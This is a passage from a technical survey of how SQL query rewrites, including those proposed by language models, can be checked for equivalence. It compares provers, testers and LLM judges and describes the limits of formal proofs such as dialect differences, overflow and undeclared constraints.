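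| Model | Spider, equivalent | Spider, not equivalent | Assignment, equivalent | Assignment, not equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama-7B | 88.8% | 3.2% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| Code Llama-13B | 100.0% | 0.5% | 99.7% | 5.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.8% | 15.3% | 98.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 98.2% | 3.2% | 98.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4 | 87.3% | 66.7% | 71.0% | 45.8% |

Every model except GPT-4 answered "equivalent" almost regardless of the queries. Overall accuracy obscures this bias, because always answering "equivalent" would be right on 67% of the Spider pairs. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the share of non-equivalent Spider pairs that GPT-3.5 judged correctly to 56.6%, but lowered GPT-4's share on non-equivalent assignment pairs to 36.5%. Small changes to the prompt, such as an extra semicolon, could change a model's output considerably.

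Singh and Bedathur present coverage as the main advantage of language models. SQLSolver could process only 30% of the assignment pairs, and GPT-4 was right on 52% of the rest, which is close to guessing between two possible verdicts. The labels are also uncertain because they come from running the queries on test databases, so some pairs labelled "equivalent" may return different results on other data.

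These models are now obsolete, and later results are better. In *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025), a version of GPT-4 recognised 89% of equivalent pairs and 82% of non-equivalent ones, and 95% of the pairs it called equivalent were equivalent. The last figure is that high partly because most pairs in the test were equivalent. If half of an agent's rewrites were wrong, then at the same error rates about one in six accepted rewrites would be wrong.

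GPT-5 was wrong about 1 in 20 template pairs in Mang and colleagues' sample. Elsewhere, it accepted `SELECT * FROM v WHERE TRUE` as equivalent to the same query with the condition `v.c >= v.c OR v.c < v.c`, even though the second query drops every row where `c` is NULL.

In a matching sample of 20 templates that SQLSolver had proved, all were correct. But of ten templates that it failed to prove, eight were equivalent, compared with five of ten that GPT-5 rejected.

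The newest measurement used small imperative programs instead of SQL. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, 200 pairs of equivalent programs. Each model reached the right verdict on at least 66% of the pairs. Because every pair was equivalent, the test cannot measure a bias towards answering "equivalent", but it does show that a model can reach the right verdict without producing a correct proof.

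One pair of programs computes a row of pixels for an image of the Mandelbrot set. The original program sets x and y to zero at the end of each pixel, and the optimized version does so at the start of the next. Opus 5.5 correctly called the programs equivalent, but its explanation assumed that x and y have the same values in both programs at the start of each pass of the outer loop. In one sample run, (x, y) is (0, 0) in the original and (5, 0) in the optimized version at the start of the second pass.

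Wang and colleagues then asked the models for proofs in a format that a program can check. Each proof consists of claims about what holds before and after each part of the two programs, and an SMT solver tests whether these claims are true and fit together. The solver tests only a limited number of repetitions of each loop, so an accepted proof is weaker than one checked by a proof assistant. For the Mandelbrot pair, Opus 5.5 now had to treat the time before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last pixel as separate cases. It completed the proof after two rounds of revision.

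Without feedback, the checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs, with rates between 36% and 94%. When the models could read the checker's feedback and revise their proofs, the overall rate rose to 80%, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%. However, some accepted proofs relied on the solver for most of their steps. On 146 tasks that both GPT-6.1 Sol and the weaker GPT-6 Luna passed, steps that the models assumed without proving and the solver then confirmed covered 7% of the program statements for Sol and 77% for Luna.

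The models were less reliable at checking individual steps. They accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver had refuted, and a single false step invalidates a proof.

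## What share of real rewrites can be certified

Two studies from 2026 report very different shares. Narasayya and Chaudhuri report that QO-Verify, a checker built on SQL Server's optimizer, certified about 37% of candidate rewrites. Ke and colleagues report that Logos, in which a language model writes machine-checked proofs, solved 86.9% of its query pairs. Most of the gap comes from differences in the kind of pairs tested and in what each percentage counts. When a language model could change a query in any way, QO-Verify certified only 8% of the candidates.

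### AI rewrites of customer queries at Microsoft

Earlier studies of AI rewriting mostly used public benchmarks, whose queries and tuning tips have probably been in the models' training data. Narasayya and Chaudhuri therefore added queries from four customers' private databases:

| Source | Queries | Median tables per query | Share of all candidates | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics retailer | 39 | 3 | 13% | 38% |
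| Software company's sales | 40 | 16 | 10% | 31% |
| Book retailer's sales | 25 | 4 | 5% | 36% |
| Business management software | 12 | 10 | 5% | 48% |
| TPC-DS benchmark | 99 | 5 | 24% | 35% |
| JOB benchmark | 113 | 8 | 38% | 39% |
| TPC-H benchmark | 22 | 3 | 5% | 35% |

That makes 116 customer queries and 234 benchmark queries, though the paper's introduction gives 118 and 224. Before the experiment, the researchers tuned each database's indexes with SQL Server's advisor so that a rewrite could not look good merely by making up for a missing index.

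GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 each received every query with four different prompts. Each prompt also included the table sizes and the original query's execution plan. If a rewrite was invalid or less than twice as fast as the original, the model got up to two more attempts, so one query could produce as many as 24 rewrites.

About 32% of the rewrites returned different rows from the original query, and the researchers discarded them. A few of these may have been correct rewrites of queries with a row limit and tied rows. QO-Verify certified more than 1,150 of the more than 3,100 remaining candidates.

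The result depended heavily on the prompt. The speed columns here cover all candidates, certified or not:

| What the prompt asked for | Certified | At least 1.5 times as fast | At least 2 times | At least 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints to the optimizer | 95% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| Computing repeated parts once | 24% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| Combining similar subqueries | 20% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
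| Any faster equivalent query | 8% | 25% | 14% | 5% |

Hints were the easiest to certify. Hints and unrestricted rewrites reached a 1.5-fold speedup equally often, and more often than the other kinds of rewrite. But unrestricted rewrites tended to look least like the original query, and QO-Verify could rarely show that the two were equivalent. Narasayya and Chaudhuri conclude that limiting what the model may change could increase the share of rewrites that can be certified.

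### What a hundred proposals yield

About 32 of every 100 rewrites the models proposed gave a wrong answer on the database they were run on. QO-Verify certified 37% of the other 68, which is 25, and left 43 undecided. Nobody knows how many of those 43 are correct, so the share of correct rewrites that QO-Verify certified could be anywhere from 37%, if all 43 are correct, to 100%, if none are.

Hints inflate these figures. They don't change what a query asks for, so a certificate for a hint is unsurprising. The unweighted average of the four certification rates is 36.75%, close to the overall 37%, which suggests that the four prompts produced similar numbers of candidates. If so, hints account for nearly two thirds of all the certificates, and QO-Verify certified only about 17% of the candidates from the other three prompts.

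Excluding hints also raises the share of wrong rewrites, assuming that hints never altered a result. All 32 wrong rewrites would then come from the 83 proposals that were not hints. Out of 100 such proposals, about 39 would be wrong, 11 would be certified, and 50 would be undecided.

### The price of insisting on proof

A cautious company would use only certified rewrites. To see what this costs, Narasayya and Chaudhuri took the fastest candidate for each query and compared it with the fastest certified one. The figures are reductions in running time:

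| | Customer queries, any candidate | Customer queries, certified only | Benchmarks, any candidate | Benchmarks, certified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 3% | −2% | 7% | 0% |
| Median | 29% | 2% | 46% | 6% |
| 75th percentile | 59% | 10% | 74% | 59% |
| 90th percentile | 81% | 63% | 86% | 83% |
| 95th percentile | 90% | 79% | 90% | 88% |

For the median customer query, nearly the whole gain disappears. At the 75th percentile it falls from 59% to 10%, while benchmark queries keep most of theirs. The best results survive better, and one customer query in ten still runs at least 63% faster with a certified rewrite. (The −2% is a slowdown, which a company would avoid by keeping the original query.)

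This difference between customers and benchmarks arises because the fast rewrites of customer queries were more often ones that QO-Verify could not certify. The overall share of certified candidates, weighted by the number of candidates, is about 37% for both.

One of them came from the cosmetics retailer. Simplified, the original query adds up quantities per part, adds them up again per part and supplier, and joins the two results:

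```
SELECT a.part, b.supplier, a.total AS part_total,
       b.total AS supplier_total
FROM (SELECT part, SUM(qty) AS total
      FROM items GROUP BY part) AS a
JOIN (SELECT part, supplier, SUM(qty) AS total
      FROM items GROUP BY part, supplier) AS b
ON a.part = b.part
```

The model's version uses window functions, which attach a total to every row without merging the rows:

```
SELECT DISTINCT part, supplier,
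  SUM(qty) OVER (PARTITION BY part) AS part_total,
  SUM(qty) OVER (PARTITION BY part, supplier)
    AS supplier_total
FROM items WHERE part IS NOT NULL
```

Suppose supplier A delivered 3 and then 4 units of part 1, and supplier B delivered 5. The original returns (1, A, 12, 7) and (1, B, 12, 5). The rewrite first produces the row for A twice, once per delivery, and `DISTINCT` removes the repeat. The two queries return the same rows on any data, because all rows with the same part and supplier get the same two totals. The customer's version of this rewrite ran 1.9 times as fast, but SQL Server has no rule for the step, so QO-Verify returned "unknown".

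Some of the apparent loss may not be real. An uncertified rewrite can be fast because it does less work than the question requires, which would inflate the "any candidate" columns.

Asking the model for more rewrites of each query also matters. With GPT-5, a single rewrite per query cut running time by 18% at the 75th percentile, and the best of three cut it by 49%, with uncertified candidates included in both figures. The best certified rewrites from GPT-5 were not significantly better overall than those from the much smaller GPT-4o-mini.

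The researchers also tried QED, the solver-based prover that matches queries recursively, on roughly a thousand AI rewrites of customer queries. It proved none of them equivalent to the originals.

### 389 pairs from tests, benchmarks and applications

Ke and colleagues compared Logos with three older provers on pairs from six collections. No pair is a free rewrite by a language model.

- Calcite supplied 236 pairs. They come from tests of the Calcite optimizer and all use one small schema of six tables.
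- WeTune supplied 50. They are changes that developers made to queries in seven open-source applications, some with more than 300 tables.
- The TPC-DS variants are 14 pairs of official benchmark queries and their official alternative versions.
- Another 59 pairs start from queries in TPC-H and DSB, a relative of TPC-DS. Ke and colleagues made each second version by applying a single rewrite with Calcite's rewrite engine.
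- The last 30 come from earlier research papers.

Each tool had up to four hours per pair. "Operators" in the table counts the joins, filters, groupings and similar steps in the larger query of a pair:

| Collection | Pairs | Median operators | Logos | SQLSolver | QED | Cosette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier research | 30 | 6 | 93.3% | 76.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Calcite | 236 | 6 | 96.2% | 77.5% | 66.1% | 15.3% |
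| TPC-H | 22 | 12 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 22.7% | 0% |
| DSB | 37 | 22 | 64.9% | 24.3% | 51.4% | 0% |
| TPC-DS variants | 14 | 34.5 | 64.3% | 21.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| WeTune | 50 | 9.5 | 68.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| All | 389 | | 86.9% | 64.0% | 54.8% | 12.9% |

Calcite makes up 61% of the pairs, so the last row mostly reflects Calcite results. Without Calcite and the pairs from earlier research, 123 pairs remain, of which Logos solved 67%, SQLSolver 35% and QED 33%. The WeTune pairs are closest to what a company would want to check, since people made these changes to real applications. Logos solved 34 of them, ran out of time on 13 and could not handle 3.

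On the 104 pairs that involve sorting or row limits, Logos solved 73.1%, compared with 41.3% for SQLSolver, 33.7% for QED and 4.8% for Cosette.

The tools complement each other. The three older tools together solved 289 pairs, or 74%, usually within seconds. Logos solved 72 that none of them could, but missed 23 that at least one of them solved. Together, the four tools solved 361 pairs, or 93%.

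### What "solved" counts

Ke and colleagues count a pair as solved when a tool determines whether the two queries are equivalent. Logos solved 338 pairs, proving 243 equivalent and 95 not equivalent. It certified 62% of all pairs as equivalent, which is the figure to compare with QO-Verify's 37%.

The comparison with QED also changes, because QED can prove that two queries are equivalent but not that they differ. Its 213 solved pairs are presumably all proofs of equivalence, only 30 fewer than Logos has.

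Ninety-five non-equivalent pairs is a surprisingly high number for collections made up largely of deliberate rewrites. The rewrites in Calcite's tests are meant to preserve the query's answer, and He and colleagues consider all but four of 397 pairs from those tests equivalent. If no more than four of the 95 came from Calcite, at least 91 of the 111 pairs that Logos solved in the other collections would have to be non-equivalent. That is hard to believe of rewrites that an optimizer's rules generated or that developers put into their applications.

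More likely, Logos rejects many pairs that other researchers call equivalent, because of its stricter definition of equivalence or errors in translation. A pair could then count as "solved" by two tools that gave opposite answers.

### Calcite scores over the years

Calcite's tests have long been the common benchmark for SQL provers. But scores from different papers are hard to compare because each group selects and translates the tests differently. Mang and colleagues mention roughly 200 equivalent pairs, Ke and colleagues use 236, and Gadgil and colleagues use 397.

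The share certified depends heavily on which pairs are counted. SeQLean proved 112 of the 397 pairs, or 28%, but the same proofs would amount to 43% if the 136 pairs with SQL it does not support were left out. The scores that Ke and colleagues measured for SQLSolver, QED and Cosette are more comparable, since all three ran on the same pairs and machine with the same time limit. Scores rose from 15.3% for Cosette (2017) to 77.5% for SQLSolver (2023), though QED (2024), the newest of the three, scored lower than SQLSolver.

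With Logos at 96.2%, the Calcite pairs no longer leave much room to tell better tools apart.

### Conflicting reports about TPC-DS

Narasayya and Chaudhuri write that current solver-based checkers cannot verify any AI rewrite of a TPC-DS query. Lee, Dutt and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim in *Verified LLM-Based Query Rewriting for Microsoft SQL Server*. Both papers cite the 2026 conference paper on LITHE, an AI rewriting system from the Indian Institute of Science and Microsoft Research.

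In *Query Rewriting via LLMs*, LITHE's developers (Dharwada, Devrani and colleagues, 2025) ran the system with GPT-4o on 88 slow TPC-DS queries in PostgreSQL. For 26 of them, LITHE found a rewrite that the optimizer expected to be at least 1.5 times as fast, and a competing system found one for another query. QED proved 9 of these 27 rewrites correct. Devrani's (2025) thesis on the same project, *Declarative Query Transformation Using LLMs*, reports that QED and SQLSolver together proved 11 of the 27 correct.

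The provers certified about 40% of the AI rewrites of TPC-DS queries in this small group. The result for customer queries comes from a separate test that Narasayya and Chaudhuri ran themselves.

The 16 unproved rewrites passed tests on sampled data to which the developers had added rows designed to expose typical mistakes, and the developers also checked the rewrites by hand. *GenRewrite* (Liu and Mozafari, 2024) relied on a testing tool followed by manual inspection for its TPC-DS rewrites.

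Manual inspection can miss things, as a LITHE rewrite printed in Devrani's thesis shows. The original divides the number of morning sales by the number of evening sales, using two separate counts. Reduced to one table, the two versions are:

```
SELECT (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM sales
        WHERE hour BETWEEN 8 AND 9)
     / (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM sales
        WHERE hour BETWEEN 19 AND 20)

SELECT SUM(CASE WHEN hour BETWEEN 8 AND 9
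           THEN 1 ELSE 0 END)
     / SUM(CASE WHEN hour BETWEEN 19 AND 20
           THEN 1 ELSE 0 END)
FROM sales
WHERE hour BETWEEN 8 AND 9 OR hour BETWEEN 19 AND 20
```

The rewrite reads the table only once. But if there are no sales in those hours, both counts in the original are 0, and PostgreSQL stops with a division-by-zero error. In the rewrite, each `SUM` over no rows is NULL, so the query returns NULL. A user might well prefer that, but the queries are not equivalent if equivalence includes raising the same errors.

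Devrani concludes that logic-based checkers have limited coverage of industrial queries. A database administrator therefore has to make the final decision on the rewrites they cannot verify, so LITHE cannot run fully automatically in front of a database.

### Why the shares differ so much

QED appears in all of these studies, so its results show how much depends on the queries:

| Pairs | Number | Solved by QED |
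|---|---|---|
| Calcite tests | 236 | 66% |
| LITHE study's rewrites of TPC-DS queries | 27 | 33% |
| Developers' changes (WeTune) | 50 | 30% |
| Official TPC-DS variants | 14 | 14% |
| AI rewrites of customer queries | about 1,000 | 0% |

The size of the change explains part of this. An optimizer test usually checks one rule, so its two queries differ by a single step. A language model that restructures a whole query may take many steps at once, and a prover has to handle all of them. Suppose a prover can handle 77.5% of single steps, as SQLSolver does with the Calcite pairs, and that the steps in a longer rewrite succeed or fail independently. It would certify 36% of rewrites with four steps and 8% of those with ten. Real steps are not independent, but even a prover that does well on single rules is likely to do badly on free rewrites.

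Unsupported SQL matters at least as much. Of the 108 pairs that Logos solved and SQLSolver did not, SQLSolver timed out on 14, and the other 94 contained SQL it could not process. The larger benchmark queries combine many such features. Every TPC-DS variant has aggregation, sorting and a row limit, 93% have set operations such as `UNION`, and 36% have window functions.

QED's complete failure on customer queries probably has the same cause. Narasayya and Chaudhuri blame its limited support for aggregates. But if their test included the rewrites that only added hints, QED failed even when comparing queries with themselves, which suggests it couldn't read those queries at all. Ke and colleagues, by contrast, wrote adapters that translate each pair into the form each tool expects. A prover's score therefore also depends on how much work someone put into translating queries for it.

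The percentages also have different denominators. QO-Verify's 37% is a share of candidates, several of which may belong to the same query; the same results are 25% of all proposals. The LITHE study counts only rewrites with a large expected speedup, at most one per query, after tests and inspection had removed the faulty ones. Logos's 86.9% includes refutations, which help reject rewrites but do not make any query faster.

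### The missing measurement

Nobody has run QO-Verify, Logos and the solver-based provers on the same set of free AI rewrites. QO-Verify has no published score on Ke and colleagues' 389 pairs, and Logos has none on Microsoft's candidates. We therefore don't know whether Logos would certify most of the rewrites that QO-Verify leaves undecided or run out of time on them. Logos's formal version of SQL includes sums over a partition, so it can at least express the window-function rewrite from the cosmetics retailer.

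A useful test would also need to establish which rewrites are correct. Otherwise, 8% coverage could mean that a checker is weak or that most of the rewrites are wrong. Narasayya and Chaudhuri propose that researchers jointly build a collection of anonymised query pairs with manually verified rewrites. The LITHE example suggests that such a collection would need counterexample searches as well as human inspection.

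The models in the Microsoft study are also out of date. Lee and colleagues have since built QO-Verify into a tuning tool that uses GPT-5.2 by default, but they report no new coverage figure. In their worked example, the tool certified two of five rewrites, one of which ran 98% faster than the original. Newer models might make fewer mistakes, or they might restructure queries more extensively and produce rewrites that are harder to certify.

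Researchers could start with the benchmark queries, which are public, unlike the customer queries. QO-Verify left about 1,300 candidates for benchmark queries undecided. If Logos took an hour for each, the test would need about 1,300 hours of computing, a little over twice what its proof agent used for the 389 pairs.

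## What a proof of equivalence does not cover

A sound prover guarantees equivalence only for its own version of SQL and for data that obey the stated constraints. A real database system may evaluate the queries differently, and the data may break a constraint. An equivalent rewrite also keeps any mistakes in the original query.

### Arithmetic, text and errors in a running database

An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, compare two ways to compute the average age of a group of employees. With two employees, aged 20 and 21, the results are:

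| System | `AVG(age)` | `SUM(age)/COUNT(age)` |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, SQLite | 20.5 | 20 |
| MySQL | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| SQL Server | 20 | 20 |

PostgreSQL and SQLite drop the fraction when they divide one integer by another, but not when they compute an average with AVG. The bounded checker VeriEQL classifies a query that divides an integer column's SUM by its COUNT as equivalent to one that uses AVG, which is wrong for both systems.

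Integers in a database also have a largest value. A prover can show that `order_id + 5 > 15` is equivalent to `order_id > 10` because the integers in its solver have no upper limit. But if a 32-bit column in PostgreSQL contains 2,147,483,647, adding 5 exceeds the limit, so the first query stops with an error while the second returns the row.

The order in which floating-point numbers are added can change the sum, because the computer rounds after every step. In double precision, adding 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ from left to right gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, but adding the two large numbers first gives 1. A rewrite that computes subtotals before a join changes the order of addition. The original query can also return different sums on different runs, so someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

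Text values can be equal without being identical. By default, MySQL treats "ann" and "Ann" as equal, so these two queries return different spellings:

```
SELECT name  FROM customers WHERE name = 'ann'
SELECT 'ann' FROM customers WHERE name = 'ann'
```

A prover that treats equal values as interchangeable accepts the pair.

Division by zero can also make a proof that is correct in the formal model wrong in the database. `REGR_SLOPE(y, x)` returns the slope of the straight line that best fits a group of points, and `REGR_INTERCEPT(y, x)` returns its height at x = 0. The line passes through the point given by the average x and average y. Gadgil and colleagues therefore use their Lean system, SeQLean, to prove that the intercept plus the slope times `AVG(x)` can be replaced by `AVG(y)`.

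Suppose a group has one row, with x = 2 and y = 5. Computing the slope means dividing by the variance of x, which is 0. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so the slope is 0, the intercept is 5 and both queries return 5. PostgreSQL returns NULL for the slope and the intercept, so the first query returns NULL and the second returns 5. Gadgil and colleagues mention the zero denominator and write that the equivalence still holds, but this is true only in Lean.

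SeQLean can also miss other errors. If a query uses a subquery as a single value, SeQLean turns the subquery into an aggregate before it states the theorem. An aggregate always returns one value, but a database raises an error if the original subquery returns more than one row.

Functions that return random numbers or the current time cause a different problem. The difference between two calls of `RANDOM()` is almost never 0, but a prover that treats the function as an unknown constant would prove that it is always 0. Language models often rewrite a query to compute a repeated expression only once, which would also make this difference 0. And if a model replaces `CURRENT_DATE - 30` with the actual date, the rewrite passes every test that day but is wrong from the next day on. Mang and colleagues exclude such functions from Argus, their tool for finding database bugs, by searching the text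 of each expression for them.

A proof about a query template can stop applying once someone fills in the template. Suppose a rule moves the computation of p, a placeholder for a column of `orders`, from after a `LEFT JOIN` to before it. If p is a stored column, a customer without orders gets NULL either way. But if p is `IFNULL(price, 0)`, which replaces a missing price with 0, that customer gets 0 when p is computed after the join and NULL when it is computed before. Argus therefore runs each expression on rows of NULLs and on an empty table, and rejects those that could break the proof.

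### Translating queries before checking them

Every database system has its own dialect of SQL, so the same text can mean different things in different systems. An and Rigger give the example `3 * 2 || '1'`. MySQL treats `||` as "or" and returns true. SQLite first joins 2 and 1 into 21 and returns 63, while PostgreSQL multiplies first and returns 61.

Oracle treats an empty text as NULL, as *ESQ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write Oracle queries, points out. This can break a rewrite that is correct elsewhere:

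```
WHERE COALESCE(note, '') = ''
WHERE note IS NULL OR note = ''
```

`COALESCE` replaces a missing note with an empty string, so in PostgreSQL both conditions match all missing and empty notes. Oracle treats an empty string as NULL, so there the first condition compares with NULL and is never true, but the second still matches the missing notes.

Most provers accept only one dialect, so a program must first translate queries written in another. An and Rigger examined 867 reference translations from SQLite to MySQL or PostgreSQL in PARROT, a benchmark for such programs. They found that 171 did not run on the new system. Another 73, or 8.4%, ran but gave different results on at least one database. Most of the differences in MySQL came from type conversions such as the one in division, while some in PostgreSQL came from queries with more than one legal answer.

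The proof-writing system Logos follows PostgreSQL wherever the SQL standard leaves the behaviour open. This makes its certificates more reliable for PostgreSQL, but a rewrite that depends on PostgreSQL's behaviour in those cases could still fail in MySQL.

### Wrong verdicts and how to catch them

Some wrong verdicts also occur on ordinary database systems. An and Rigger report that VeriEQL found no difference between `name = 'a'` and `name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'`. A single row can distinguish them, so a higher bound would not help. VeriEQL also accepted a pair in which one query groups by a text column and the other by an integer column. In both cases it did not warn that it could not model the text properly. An and Rigger recommend that such tools return "unknown" instead.

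Other checkers have been wrong too. Using VeriEQL, He and colleagues refuted five query pairs that the older tool Cosette had reported as "checked". Mang and colleagues found ten bugs in SQLSolver and QED, which shows that even provers with an unlimited guarantee can have bugs.

An and Rigger's own tool, SQLWitness, has no model of SQL at all. It generates small databases and runs both queries on the system that will actually be used:

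1. For each data type, it starts with two arbitrary values and NULL, for example 0, 1 and NULL.
2. It adds the constants in the queries. For the condition `age >= 20`, it adds 19, 20 and 21.
3. It fills the tables with these values, respecting the constraints, and compares the two results. The tables grow from round to round.
4. It records which conditions have been true, false and unknown so far. After 19 rounds in a row without a new outcome, it gives up.

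This takes 0.12 seconds per pair on average. An and Rigger examined 1,111 query pairs, drawn from two benchmarks, that at least one of three tools had refuted. SQLWitness refuted 88% of the pairs whose difference involved text, and VeriEQL refuted 14%. For pairs whose difference involved type conversion, the figures were 82% and 12%, but there were only 17 such pairs.

SQLWitness cannot prove equivalence, and it misses differences that appear only with values it never generates. It did not distinguish sorting by `longitude` from sorting by `ABS(longitude)` because it generated no negative longitudes. A solver can derive a value that reveals the difference from the formula, so the two methods complement each other.

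The checkers get their rules for SQL from different places, which determines what they can miss:

| Checker | Source of its SQL rules | Differences it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| QED, SQLSolver | its own formulas, with unlimited integers | overflow, rounding, text comparison, errors |
| VeriEQL | its own formulas for small tables | the same, and anything above its bound |
| SeQLean | definitions in Lean, with exact fractions and sets | overflow, rounding, errors, duplicates, row order |
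| Logos | definitions in Rocq, based on PostgreSQL | behaviour of other systems, mistakes in translation |
| QO-Verify | SQL Server's own optimizer | faulty optimizer rules, errors that depend on the order of evaluation |
| SQLWitness | the running database system | anything its test data do not trigger |

### Constraints that nobody declared or enforced

Suppose the shop's orders have a `status` column, and a constraint allows only the values "open" and "closed". An AI system can then replace `status <> 'open'` with `status = 'closed'`, and a prover can certify the change. A year later, the shop starts accepting returns and adds the status "returned". The rewritten query still runs without an error, but it leaves out every returned order.

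The data can also violate a declared constraint. If every order belongs to an existing customer and `customer_id` is never NULL, the condition `customer_id IN (SELECT id FROM customers)` removes nothing, so an optimizer can drop it. But SQL Server lets administrators add a foreign key without checking the existing rows, as Gadgil and colleagues note. SQL Server marks such a key as untrusted and doesn't use it to remove joins. A prover that receives only the list of declared keys will treat this key like any other, and its proof won't hold if even one order has a nonexistent customer.

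Many rules that the data follows are not in the schema. An application might always set a column called `total` to quantity times price, although no constraint requires it. A language model might infer this rule from sample data and replace `SUM(qty * price)` with `SUM(total)`. The two queries return the same results until someone corrects a price without updating `total`.

To find out how many such rules the usual checkers can express, Gadgil and colleagues wrote sixteen rewrites that are wrong in general but correct under a particular constraint. SeQLean proved all sixteen. They then compared the constraints with those VeriEQL accepts, since its list is longer than those of QED, SQLSolver and SPES:

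| Constraint | Example of a rewrite it allows | Rewrites | VeriEQL can state it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign key, once combined with a key | dropping a join that removes nothing | 4 | yes |
| Allowed range or values | `status <> 'open'` to `status = 'closed'` | 3 | yes |
| Unique key | `COUNT(DISTINCT id)` to `COUNT(*)` | 3 | yes |
| One column determines another | `GROUP BY id, dept` to `GROUP BY id` | 2 | no |
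| Two columns match one to one | `COUNT(DISTINCT code)` to `COUNT(DISTINCT country)` | 1 | no |
| Arithmetic rule | `SUM(qty * price)` to `SUM(total)` | 3 | no |

Six of the sixteen rewrites therefore depend on a constraint that none of these four tools supports. The researchers chose the examples themselves, so the audit doesn't show how common such rewrites are in practice. The audit also leaves out Logos. According to Ke and colleagues, Logos accepts conditions on single rows, and its expressions include multiplication, so it should support the arithmetic rule. It also allows proofs under an additional precondition on the database.

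In SeQLean, every constraint that a proof may use appears as an explicit assumption of the theorem. A function called `minimalHyps` finds out which of them a rewrite needs:

1. A person or a program that analyses the data supplies a list of candidate constraints.
2. SeQLean proves the two queries equivalent under all of them.
3. It removes one constraint at a time and tries the proof again. If the proof still works, it discards the constraint, and otherwise it keeps it.
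4. For each constraint it kept, it looks for a database that satisfies all the other kept constraints but on which the queries differ.

Gadgil and colleagues supplied three candidate rules for the change from `SUM(total)` to `SUM(qty * price)`: `total = qty * price`, `qty > 0`, and a unique order number. Only the first was necessary. Without it, a single row with a quantity and price of 0 and a total of 1 makes the sums differ. So a database administrator has one rule to check instead of three.

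The list of constraints is not always the shortest possible. If a rewrite is correct under constraint X alone, or under Y and Z together, and SeQLean tries removing X first, it ends up with Y and Z. A proof in step 3 may also fail because the prover is too weak, so a constraint may be unnecessary if step 4 found no counterexample for it.

A more serious problem is that SeQLean ignores duplicates. For the shop's rewrite A, `minimalHyps` would therefore report that the limit of one order per customer is not needed.

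### When the original query is wrong

In an example from Aref and colleagues, a query for electronics spending returns $2,000 for Jane, although she placed a single order for $1,000. An equivalence check passes a faster query that repeats this error and rejects one that returns the correct $1,000. The checker's counterexample then looks like evidence against the better query. The same happens if a rewrite replaces `NOT IN` with `NOT EXISTS` and so returns customers that the original omitted because of a single NULL.

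An optimizer that runs without supervision should still reject these rewrites, because other programs may rely on the old answer. But someone should look at the counterexample, since the original query may be the one with the mistake.

Checking a query against what its author meant is harder, because the author usually hasn't stated that formally. SeQLean's developers instead have a language model write two queries for the same question, and treat a proof that the two agree as evidence that both are right. Emergence AI's *Formal Verification of SQL Queries in Lean for Enhanced Accuracy*, an earlier post about this work, suggests asking for one ordinary query and one that is easy to understand, which makes them less likely to share a mistake.

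The post's example is a query for first-time voters, where the voting age is 18 and the last election was five years ago. The correct condition is `age >= 18 AND age - 5 < 18`. Writing `<=` instead of `<` wrongly includes people who are exactly 23. (The post prints the faulty condition with a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so it would match nobody.) If the query uses dates of birth and selects only men in one constituency, the error changes the result only if a male voter there was born on one specific day. Random test data would probably miss the error, but the faulty query would not be equivalent to a second, correct query.

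The argument that matching queries are probably right assumes that the two queries fail independently. Suppose each is wrong 20% of the time, and there are ten equally likely ways to be wrong. Both are right in 64% of cases and make the same mistake in 0.4%, so fewer than 1 in 100 matching pairs are wrong. But if the wording of 10% of questions leads to the same mistake in both queries, and the error rates for the rest are unchanged, about 15% of matching pairs are wrong.

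The two queries are likely to share mistakes because they come from the same question and the same column names, and often from the same model. Aref and colleagues say that people naturally write the query that double-counts Jane's order, so a second attempt may well contain the same join.

Human programmers have the same problem. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 people independently wrote programs from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Gadgil and colleagues don't measure how often language models make the same mistake twice, so their claim that a matching pair is "strong evidence" is so far an assumption. Using models from different companies might help, but it would not remove an ambiguity in the question.

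Two queries written for the same question also often return different results. An and Rigger compared queries written by GPT-5.4 with the reference queries in three test collections. They found databases on which the results differed for 57% and 59% of the pairs in two collections, and for 91% in the third, which comes from real queries on Stack Exchange data. Some of these differences probably don't matter to the person asking, but an agent that requires equivalence would have to reject every query that differs or ask someone.

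A weaker check tests one property that any correct answer must have. Every eligible voter is an adult, so Gadgil and colleagues also ask for a query that returns all adults and prove that the voters returned by the original query are a subset of them. This catches a query that includes 16-year-olds, but not one that selects adults from the wrong constituency or returns nobody. The property is useful because it is simple enough for a person to confirm without reading the full query.

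Some systems use even rougher tests. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), a method for generating Oracle queries, compares results with those of a reference query if one exists. In ordinary use there is none, and the system "cannot certify correctness". It then checks, for example, whether more than half of the values are NULL, which can be a sign of a faulty join, but Jane's $2,000 would pass that test.

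The remaining check is human review, which also has a mixed record, as shown by the LITHE rewrite with the division by zero and the faulty reference queries that SpotIt exposed.

Reviewers probably do better with a small example than with two long queries. Few people would spot the double counting by reading the SQL, but anyone at the company can say whether a customer with one $1,000 order for a laptop and a phone spent $1,000 or $2,000. A counterexample search can produce such questions when the two versions disagree, but not when both contain the same mistake.

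## How rewriting agents use the checks

A rewriting agent combines a language model with code that checks and times the rewrites the model proposes. Existing agents differ mainly in what they rely on to make the rewrite correct: a fixed set of rewrite rules, tests on data, the model's training, or a proof.

### Choosing among known rules

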